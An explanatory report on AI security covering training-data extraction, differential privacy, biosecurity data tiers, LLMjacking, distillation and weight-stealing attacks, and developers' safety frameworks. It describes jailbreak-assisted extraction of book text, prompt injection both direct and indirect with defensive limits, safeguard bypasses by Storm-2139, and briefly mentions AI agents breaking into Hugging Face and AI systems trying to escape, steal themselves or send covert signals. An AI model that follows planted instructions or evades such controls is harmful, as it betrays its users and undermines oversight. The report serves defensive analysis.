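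UK Biobank had versions of the first three safeguards but lacked a check on outgoing results. The charity estimated that checking by hand at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it plans to have an automated system in early 2027.

AI training makes the reviewers' job harder. Researchers who train a model inside the environment will usually want to export its weights, and no reviewer can tell by reading millions of numbers whether they contain a patient's record. UK Biobank's committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard data.

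### Getting training data back out of a model

Models can memorise some of their training data word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would repeat long passages of books despite safeguards against it. They gave each model a short opening passage, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the real text. The table shows their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from August and September 2025.

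| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The percentages count only long passages that match the book almost exactly, so they are unlikely to include lucky guesses. They can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of the researchers' other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked again in December 2025.

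A medical record is probably harder to extract from a model than a famous novel. Copies and quotations of the novel appear all over the web, so a model may be trained on the same sentences many times, while a hospital record may appear only once. The researchers could also check their results against the book, whereas someone trying to extract a stranger's diagnosis would often have no way to tell a memorised record from an invented one.

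A developer who looks only for exact copies of training data could easily underestimate the risk of a leak, because a patient whose record is reproduced with one word changed has still lost their privacy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that larger models generally leaked more in tests on older open-weight models. For one passage, the tested model had no measurable chance of continuing with the exact words, but an 86% chance of continuing with at most five small edits.

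### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. The data's owner adds random noise while calculating a statistic or training a model, so that the result would be nearly as likely without that person's record.

Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be the calculation, including its noise. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

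Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including one person's data can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that Anna's record is in a dataset of HIV patients. A result published with differential privacy at ε = 1 can raise the odds to at most 2.72 to 1, or a probability of about 73%. If the attacker had started at 1%, the result could raise it to at most 2.7%. At ε = 10, the odds could grow about 22,000-fold, which is hardly any protection. A claim that a system uses differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

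The noise makes results less accurate. To publish a count of patients at ε = 1, a hospital can add noise that changes the count by 1 on average. That hardly matters for a count of 2,000, but for a count of four it is an average error of 25%. Each additional answer uses up more of the privacy budget. If the hospital divides a total ε of 1 equally among 100 counts, the average error in each rises to 100, which is 5% of a count of 2,000 but makes a count of four useless.

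Training a model with differential privacy involves a similar trade-off. NSA warns that protection against membership inference can reduce a model's accuracy, and that the computation required may limit the use of such techniques. The loss of accuracy depends on ε, the task and the amount of data. It is likely to be greatest for patients with rare diseases, since the noise that hides one person can also hide a pattern that only a few people share.

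Differential privacy gives little protection to data on dangerous viruses. It hides individual records but preserves the general patterns that someone designing a pathogen would want. The owner of such data therefore has to control who can train models on it.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

More than 100 researchers called for controls on the most dangerous biological data after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) took up that call in *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* makes a detailed proposal to sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them.

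| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, limits on download speed, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity | Physical login keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
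| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use | Secure research environment, confidential computing, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | How to enhance such traits beyond known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass advance screening | As BDL-3, with stricter identity checks and a record of the data's origin |

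Bloomfield and colleagues put "the vast majority" of biological data in BDL-0, but don't give a percentage. The levels would apply only to newly created data, so anything already public would stay public. The researchers think controls could still help because producing new biological data takes expertise and expensive laboratory work, while computing power and code are easier to get.

The proposal rests on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. Some early evidence supports this, since models trained without certain viral data did worse on tasks involving those viruses. The higher levels also rest on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a model than its genetic sequence alone. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce and spread, and if others can predict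 more dangerous traits this way, BDL-1 data would need stronger protection.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes also using the levels to decide which models need a review. Developers would weigh a model's risks and benefits before training it on any data from BDL-1 to BDL-4. This is easier to apply than asking them to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

### Would restrictions slow down medicine?

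Medical research depends on shared data. Aveggio and colleagues say that large shared collections speed up the development of vaccines and treatments for future pandemics, and that better data would also help detect unfamiliar pathogens. Having to wait for permission may delay researchers and lead some to choose another topic.

Past experience supports this concern. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. When UK Biobank moved to its platform, medical imaging researchers objected because the platform lacked tools they needed, so the charity exempted some projects. After the charity closed the platform in April, users reported that the closure threatened thesis deadlines and delayed funded work.

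The main reply is that tiering leaves most data open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports the researchers' argument that only a narrow range of data needs protection. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a guaranteed deadline for decisions, an independent appeal for scientists, and public funding for secure research environments that small laboratories can afford.

Controlled access can make more data available. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data are held in separate collections that work poorly together, and that this harms both research and security. An owner who now refuses to share a sensitive dataset might agree if users could analyse it without taking a copy.

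The reply is convincing for biology as a whole, since a cancer researcher or plant breeder would rarely need restricted data. It is weaker for virologists, because even BDL-1 includes new genome sequences of viruses that infect animals or plants. A rule that covers a small share of all data could therefore affect much of their daily work. How much it slows them down depends on whether an ordinary BDL-1 request takes minutes or months.

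Outbreaks are the hardest case, because the data scientists most urgently need to share may also be among the most dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but it would not help with preparation beforehand, and nobody could withdraw the published data afterwards.

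## Can a model be exploited or copied without breaking in?

A developer that keeps its model's weights on guarded servers still has to answer requests, often without knowing who is sending them. Protecting the weights from being copied therefore does little to stop thieves who use stolen access keys, competitors who train an imitation on the model's answers, or strangers who plant instructions in text that an AI agent reads.

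### From stolen key to resale

A program sends an API key, a string of characters, with every request so that the provider knows which customer to charge. The provider charges that customer even if a thief sent the key. LLMjacking exploits this by using or reselling access to a language model through stolen accounts or keys. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024 and compares them to cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

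LLMjacking can run up a huge bill in hours, much faster than cryptojacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the highest losses as more than $100,000 in a single day and a total of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the intruders.

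The people who steal access to AI models and those who sell it are often different, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One group breaks into a company's cloud account or collects keys that programmers have accidentally published with their code. Another runs what the researchers call an LLM mixer, a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. A subscriber may never see whose account pays for the requests, as menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out.

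One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe it can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. An attacker who supplied Jet Night sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, which suggests that victims can lose far more than the thieves earn.

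These are extreme cases, and menow.fr warns against treating them as typical bills. But demand seems to be growing, since Techzine reports that the average price of an AI account on this market doubled in 2026. Mandiant handled incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) quotes Allan Juma of the security firm ESET, who believes that large banks and telecoms companies in South Africa have become primary targets, though he concedes that there is little local data. 林 reports a suspected link between the Fireworks breach and the same trade.

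In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders used stolen keys to turn on AI services that the victim had not turned on. A company that buys no AI therefore still needs an alert for when someone turns on these services.

### Storm-2139

Attackers can also use stolen access to produce harmful content under somebody else's name. Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' credentials found in public sources. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service among the targets. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, the group got around the services' safeguards and resold the access, with instructions for making sexual images of people, many of them celebrities, without their consent.

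Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) announced an amended complaint naming the main developers of the group's tools, four people from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The lawsuit took about two months to identify even some of the defendants, while a provider can cancel a stolen credential in minutes. Neither measure can retrieve the images that the group's customers had already made.

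### Stolen login sessions

A thief may not need a key or a password if they can copy a session cookie, the small piece of data a website gives the browser to keep someone logged in. Because the site issues the cookie after the two-factor check, a thief who copies it doesn't have to pass that check.

In August 2026, some users of Anthropic's Claude had their login sessions hijacked. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) attributes this to common malware that copies saved passwords and cookies from a computer. The malware was not specific to Claude, and one user traced the infection to a pirated game.

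Anthropic signed the affected users out, which stopped the stolen cookies from working. It also removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. These steps did not remove the malware, which could copy a new cookie as soon as the user logged in again, so Anthropic told users to clean their computers before changing their passwords.

### Why replacing a key ends the misuse

The provider's server checks the key or cookie on every request, so once the provider cancels it, every copy stops working, including copies the owner never knew about. Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and cancelled the keys.

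Putting a new key into the company's own configuration file leaves the old one working, according to menow.fr, so the owner has to cancel the old key with the provider.

The owner also has to respond quickly. In an experiment described by GBHackers (2025), the security firm Entro Labs deliberately published working Amazon cloud keys on sites such as GitHub. Attackers started probing them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. An automatic spending cap can act sooner than a person. At $120,000 an hour, a $5,000 cap would have stopped the Jet Night supplier after two and a half minutes. However, a cap also cuts off a company's own customers on an unusually busy day.

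Cancelling one key isn't enough if the intruder has used it to obtain others. Some of the attackers in Google's report created extra accounts and disguised one as a billing tool. Another exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, the request-routing software from the Mercor case, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Like Cursor, the victim must then work out everything that the first key gave access to.

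### What distillation copies

Cancelling an account does not remove the answers its user has already saved, which can be valuable as training material. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about competitors who distill a provider's model in violation of its terms of service.

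The student trains on pairs of questions and answers. At each position in an answer, training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability *q* that it gives to the token the teacher chose. Training does this by reducing the sum of −ln *q* over all the tokens. A token adds 4.6 to the sum if the student gives it a 1% probability, but only 0.7 if the student gives it 50%.

Some services also show how probable the other tokens were, which gives the student much more to learn from. According to HPE Community, a forum run by the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a model usually chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens at each step. The chosen token gives the student a single data point, while the full list of probabilities also shows which alternatives came close. A written-out chain of reasoning similarly helps the student by showing how the teacher reached the answer.

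The student learns the teacher's behaviour mainly in the areas the questions covered. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, and a small student may learn the style of good answers without learning to solve new problems. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over either, because the copier can leave refusals out of the training data.

An egress limit is almost useless here, because the answers are what customers pay for. At about 4 bytes a token, a billion tokens take up 4 GB, 1/500 the size of the 2 TB weights file in the earlier example. A 100 kB/s connection would transfer them in about 11 hours.

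### Calculating weights from answers

For some models, an attacker can recover the weights themselves, not just copy the model's behaviour. HPE Community credits *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and colleagues, with establishing the theory. Suppose a simple model calculates a probability from a known formula with 50 unknown weights. Each exact probability it returns gives one equation, so about 50 suitable answers can be enough to solve for all the weights.

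Large language models have far too many weights for this to work directly. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of models that companies were selling access to. This layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of *V* possible tokens. Because *h* is much smaller than *V*, the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can work out *h* and then the layer itself, apart from a change of coordinates.

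One layer cannot run on its own, so this attack fell far short of stealing a usable model. Providers can make the attack much harder by revealing less detail about the probabilities. Most users would lose nothing, although some developers use the probabilities to judge how reliable an answer is.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

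Google has seen larger campaigns. According to Techzine, attempts to extract the abilities of its models sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts.

The White House took up the accusation in April in a memo from its science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of hiding behind proxy accounts and bypassing models' safeguards. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

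The most detailed allegations came in September, when the NSA, FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and think the Chinese government probably knew.

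| Company | Period alleged | Abilities the company allegedly copied | Models it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agent functions | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics | Kimi-K2, Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation | Qwen family |
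| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, agent functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning | Not specified |

The companies allegedly used middlemen known as transfer stations, which pass on requests and hide their country of origin. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and spread their requests over many providers. If one provider blocked them, their software automatically switched to another.

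### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. That is a much stronger claim than saying the companies used distillation, and it has weaker evidence.

Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But one of the 12, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, after the stated period. R1 had come out early that year, so GPT-5 can't have been used to train the original version. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but even then, the list is little help in understanding how DeepSeek built the first R1.

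The volume is also hard to interpret. A few billion tokens is very little compared with the trillions that a model like Qwen2 first learns from, but a small amount of well-chosen text can make a big difference later, when a developer teaches the model to reason or write software.

The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If DeepSeek paid $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens would have cost $15,000, which hardly changes the total. The omission is large only if the true cost includes what American developers spent creating the abilities that were distilled.

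Distillation also doesn't remove the need for computing power. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, cites a Chinese blogger's report that DeepSeek V4 handles only text because the company was short of computing power and money. It treats chip export limits and measures against distillation as complementary. Chips would matter much less if distillation explained nearly all of a model's abilities.

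Others question how the debate is framed. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation within a long-running argument over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, says such beliefs shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

The accusers have their own interests, since Anthropic and Google compete with the companies they accuse and the US government wants to keep its country's lead. Still, they describe similar behaviour, and Anthropic can count the requests in its own records, so large-scale distillation probably took place. How much it contributed to the Chinese models is much less certain. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the accused companies have what is needed to do this.

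### What the countermeasures cost honest users

A provider has to distinguish copiers from customers who look much like them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs the agencies recommend watching for. They include continuous use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, coordinated groups of accounts, sudden changes in identifying details, and subscriptions used as heavily as a large company's account.

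Monitoring the timing and volume of requests intrudes fairly little on users' privacy, but these are becoming less reliable signs of misuse because an honest customer may also run agents all night or buy a subscription for one big job. Reading users' prompts would give the provider better evidence but intrude more on their privacy.

Even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones used to copy its model. If the monitor flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones, it flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Nearly a third of the flagged accounts are then honest, so the harm to honest customers depends on what the provider does to flagged accounts.

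The provider could ask for proof of identity, which would make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts. For a business, this means little more than paperwork, but a private user gives up anonymity, and someone without the right documents may lose access to the service. The provider also then holds copies of those documents, which are attractive to thieves. A thief using a stolen account can still pass unnoticed, because the account's real owner has already completed the check. Requiring strict checks only for very heavy use would spare most people these drawbacks.

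The agencies also recommend altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A provider can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, or switch the account to a less capable model without telling the user. This is the most troubling of the recommendations, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would pay for a good model, get a worse one and have no way of knowing. That could be dangerous if the customer is using the model to fix a security flaw. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, who might otherwise publish results for the wrong model.

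Altered answers may not work for long. The agencies report that the copiers have sophisticated ways of checking answer quality to detect such defences. A provider would do better to save secret changes for confirmed cases and to use open measures on accounts it only suspects, such as a lower usage limit, which an honest customer can see and appeal against.

Another suggestion is to add random noise to the model's outputs, which the agencies describe as differential privacy. The noise makes extraction harder, but it also makes answers less accurate for every customer, including those not suspected of copying. The formal guarantee is also a poor match for the problem because it protects single records, while the copier wants the general patterns. The same is true for data on dangerous viruses.

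Finally, companies can share what they know. When a campaign is spread over several services, each provider sees only part of it, and that part may look harmless. Help Net Security mentions internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns as useful to exchange. According to ASIS International, the White House plans to share its own information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Most users would notice nothing, but if one company wrongly adds a customer to a shared list, every other company may turn that customer away. Sharing only technical details, giving entries an expiry date and offering one place to appeal would reduce that risk.

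Monitoring usage volume, then checking the identities of the heaviest users, seems the best place to start because it has little effect on ordinary customers. It won't stop a patient copier with enough accounts, but it would make collecting millions of answers slower and more expensive.

### Hijacking an agent through the text it reads

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or other material that an agent will read while it works for somebody else.

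In a direct injection, the person using the model supplies the misleading text. The US agencies say MiniMax tried this on Claude Code to make it respond as if it were a MiniMax product. An indirect injection is harder for the user to notice, because the user has made an ordinary request and may never see the planted text.

Access control doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has to exceed their permissions. For example, when an AI office assistant reads a manager's email, the manager has logged in properly, the assistant is allowed to read the mailbox, and any stranger may send the manager a message. The system fails if the model follows a sentence in the message as an instruction when it should only have summarised it.

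A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so no access rule can separate them. Developers can mark part of the text as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions there, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

Attackers can also keep trying. Even if a defence stops 99% of planted instructions, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. Better training and filters are worth having, but the owner should expect an attack to succeed eventually and should limit what the agent could then do.

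The table applies some possible limits to the office assistant.

| Limit on the assistant | What a successful attacker can still do | Cost to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| It can read email but cannot send anything or open links | Make it give a misleading summary | The manager has to send every reply |
| It can open only the files needed for the current task | Reach those files | The manager has to grant access for each task |
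| A person approves every message that leaves the company | Get a harmful message past a tired or hurried reviewer | Approvals take time |
| Its permissions expire when the task ends | Cause harm during the task | The assistant needs new permissions for the next task |

The first limit is the strongest protection against leaks, because the assistant then has no way to send a stranger anything it has read, but it also removes much of the reason for having an assistant. A reasonable compromise is to split the work between one agent that can only read and summarize outside material and another that can send messages but never sees the original text. The summary could still carry the attacker's instructions to the second agent. The owner can reduce this risk by allowing only simple, fixed kinds of information to pass between them, such as a date or a yes or no.

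If an API key appears in the text an agent handles, planted instructions may get the agent to reveal it, and the thief can then sell it to an LLM mixer. Ordinary software outside the model can instead hold the key and attach it only to approved requests, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key.

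## How well are AI developers defended now, and what does the law require?

Frontier AI developers keep some details of their security private, partly because publishing them would help thieves. Outsiders therefore have to judge a company's defenses mainly by its safety framework, a document that explains which dangers the company will guard against and how. The company may be better defended than its framework suggests, or it may claim protection that nobody outside has tested.

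### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards under which it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is not the same as RAND's SL3. In the 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic aimed to make its weights "highly protected against non-state attackers". *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) lists an egress limit among the safeguards.

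Anthropic narrowed this goal about a week before the launch. The standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights. This is only partly reassuring, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

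Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. The original policy was based on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had also promised to pause if it couldn't introduce them in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares conditions for halting development, among other features.

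The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself. For the weapons risk, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. For automated research, it will fund ambitious security projects and log all critical development work, then use AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems.

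Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it had yet to match. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

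Anthropic's argument is weaker for theft than for many other risks. If a company's model is better than anything a thief could get from a rival, the rival's poor security does little to reduce the harm from losing that model. The argument is stronger when several companies have equally capable models, since a thief would then steal from the least protected one.

### OpenAI after the summer incidents

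OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security measures but doesn't say whether they are meant to stop a lone professional, a crime syndicate or a state. OpenAI encrypts weights at rest and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and logs that access. It also limits how fast authorised staff can query the weights through an interface, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted egress. The list is not meant to be complete.

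OpenAI announced tighter controls in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability in its upcoming Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger encryption of the weights.

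Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extended the work on monitoring and containment to every stage of training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

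Isolation and restricted network access should hinder outside thieves as well as AI agents trying to escape. Protection during development matters because a model can be stolen or can attack someone months before any customer uses it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, criticised Google DeepMind in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. DeepMind's framework at the time recommended higher levels for some models that speed up or automate AI research.

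Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties the company's measures to how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic attack. In the first version, published in 2025 as the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models from hacking and exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That promise is difficult to break because Meta decides what is practicable.

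In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI claimed that its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

| Developer | Attackers it claims to resist | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 standard, kept in 2026) | Non-state attackers | States, sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state |
| OpenAI | No class named | A level that outsiders could test |
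| Google DeepMind (2025) | Opportunistic professionals, for models that could help cause mass casualties | Crime syndicates, insiders and states |
| Meta (2025) | No class named | Measures that are not commercially practicable |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state actors | States |

### Which claims have outsiders checked?

OpenAI names two kinds of outside check, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification shows that the company has an organised system for managing security risks. OpenAI also commissions outside security testing. These checks make it less likely that a company has promised controls it hasn't put into practice, but they don't show whether the controls would stop a team of ten experienced criminals, let alone a state.

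Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes". It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

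Those reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete version of the report, and they can publish their criticism. But their task is to judge the company's evidence and reasoning, and the policy doesn't require them to try to steal anything.

Anthropic grades its own progress on other goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among its priorities. Its *Previous goals* marks one goal, on internal red-teaming (staff attacking the company's own safeguards), as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. But that goal concerned misuse of models through the service, so completing it is little evidence of how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

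A more convincing check would be an attempted theft by an independent team with a stated budget and starting access. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military cyber agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider passwords. The companies would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state, so these exercises would be the closest available evidence of how a developer would fare against a state attack.

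### The SL5 standard of 2026

Some weaknesses would take years to fix even after a test had revealed them, so the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, started with the measures that need the most preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in ten families. The controls add to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used US catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already following the catalogue can see what is new.

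The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The table shows why a developer would have to begin years earlier.

| Area | What the draft requires | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Enclosed rooms with shielding against eavesdropping, based on the standards for US intelligence facilities | The shielding has to form part of the construction |
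| Chips | AI chips that run only signed code and keep even their host computer from reading protected memory | Manufacturers must include these features before they finish the chip design |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and at least two people with the highest clearance in every protected area | The company needs a vetting programme, continuous monitoring and legal advice |
| Networks | No connection to outside networks, and a hardware limit on data leaving the area that holds the weights | Researchers and engineers have to change how they train and use models |
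| Suppliers | Inspections for tampering and counterfeits, and security duties for subcontractors | Every contract in the chain has to include the requirements |

Fourteen of the 43 controls, in two families, deal with buying equipment and checking suppliers. One of the more expensive purchases is shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. The draft specifies 100 decibels of shielding over a wide range of frequencies, which reduces the power of an escaping signal to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues worry about spies who pick up stray signals and about AI models that might deliberately use such signals to send messages.

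The most sensitive part of the network is the weight enclave, an isolated area where approved software can train, run or study a protected model. All code must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs there, so nobody may write and run code interactively. Each enclave must be in a single building, and any data that exceeds the outgoing limit must leave on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several data centres might therefore have to change their methods or stop doing so, but the draft leaves this question open.

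Researchers get more freedom outside the enclaves, where AI systems can run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of their code. This reflects the task force's main use case, a company whose AI does much of its research.

The standard also does not describe how to protect a public chatbot, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to run it elsewhere, with weaker isolation. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to produce more value through internal research than through sales to customers. If they are wrong, developers will face strong pressure to move their best models out of the protected network.

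Other parts of the draft depend on things that don't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for their protection, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. No method can reliably detect training data or prompts designed to sabotage a model. Private background checks may be too limited to find a state's agents, and the draft suggests that the government might help. A later version will probably add specific measures against AI systems that try to steal themselves.

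The draft also lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify its facilities, instead of requiring a government to do so. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might not provide meaningful assurance. Their contributors included senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but contributors didn't necessarily endorse the document.

### Can any working system withstand a top state operation?

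Nevo argues that companies won't reach SL5 without a national effort. A company pays for its security but suffers only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company might lose no profit in the meantime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that spend less.

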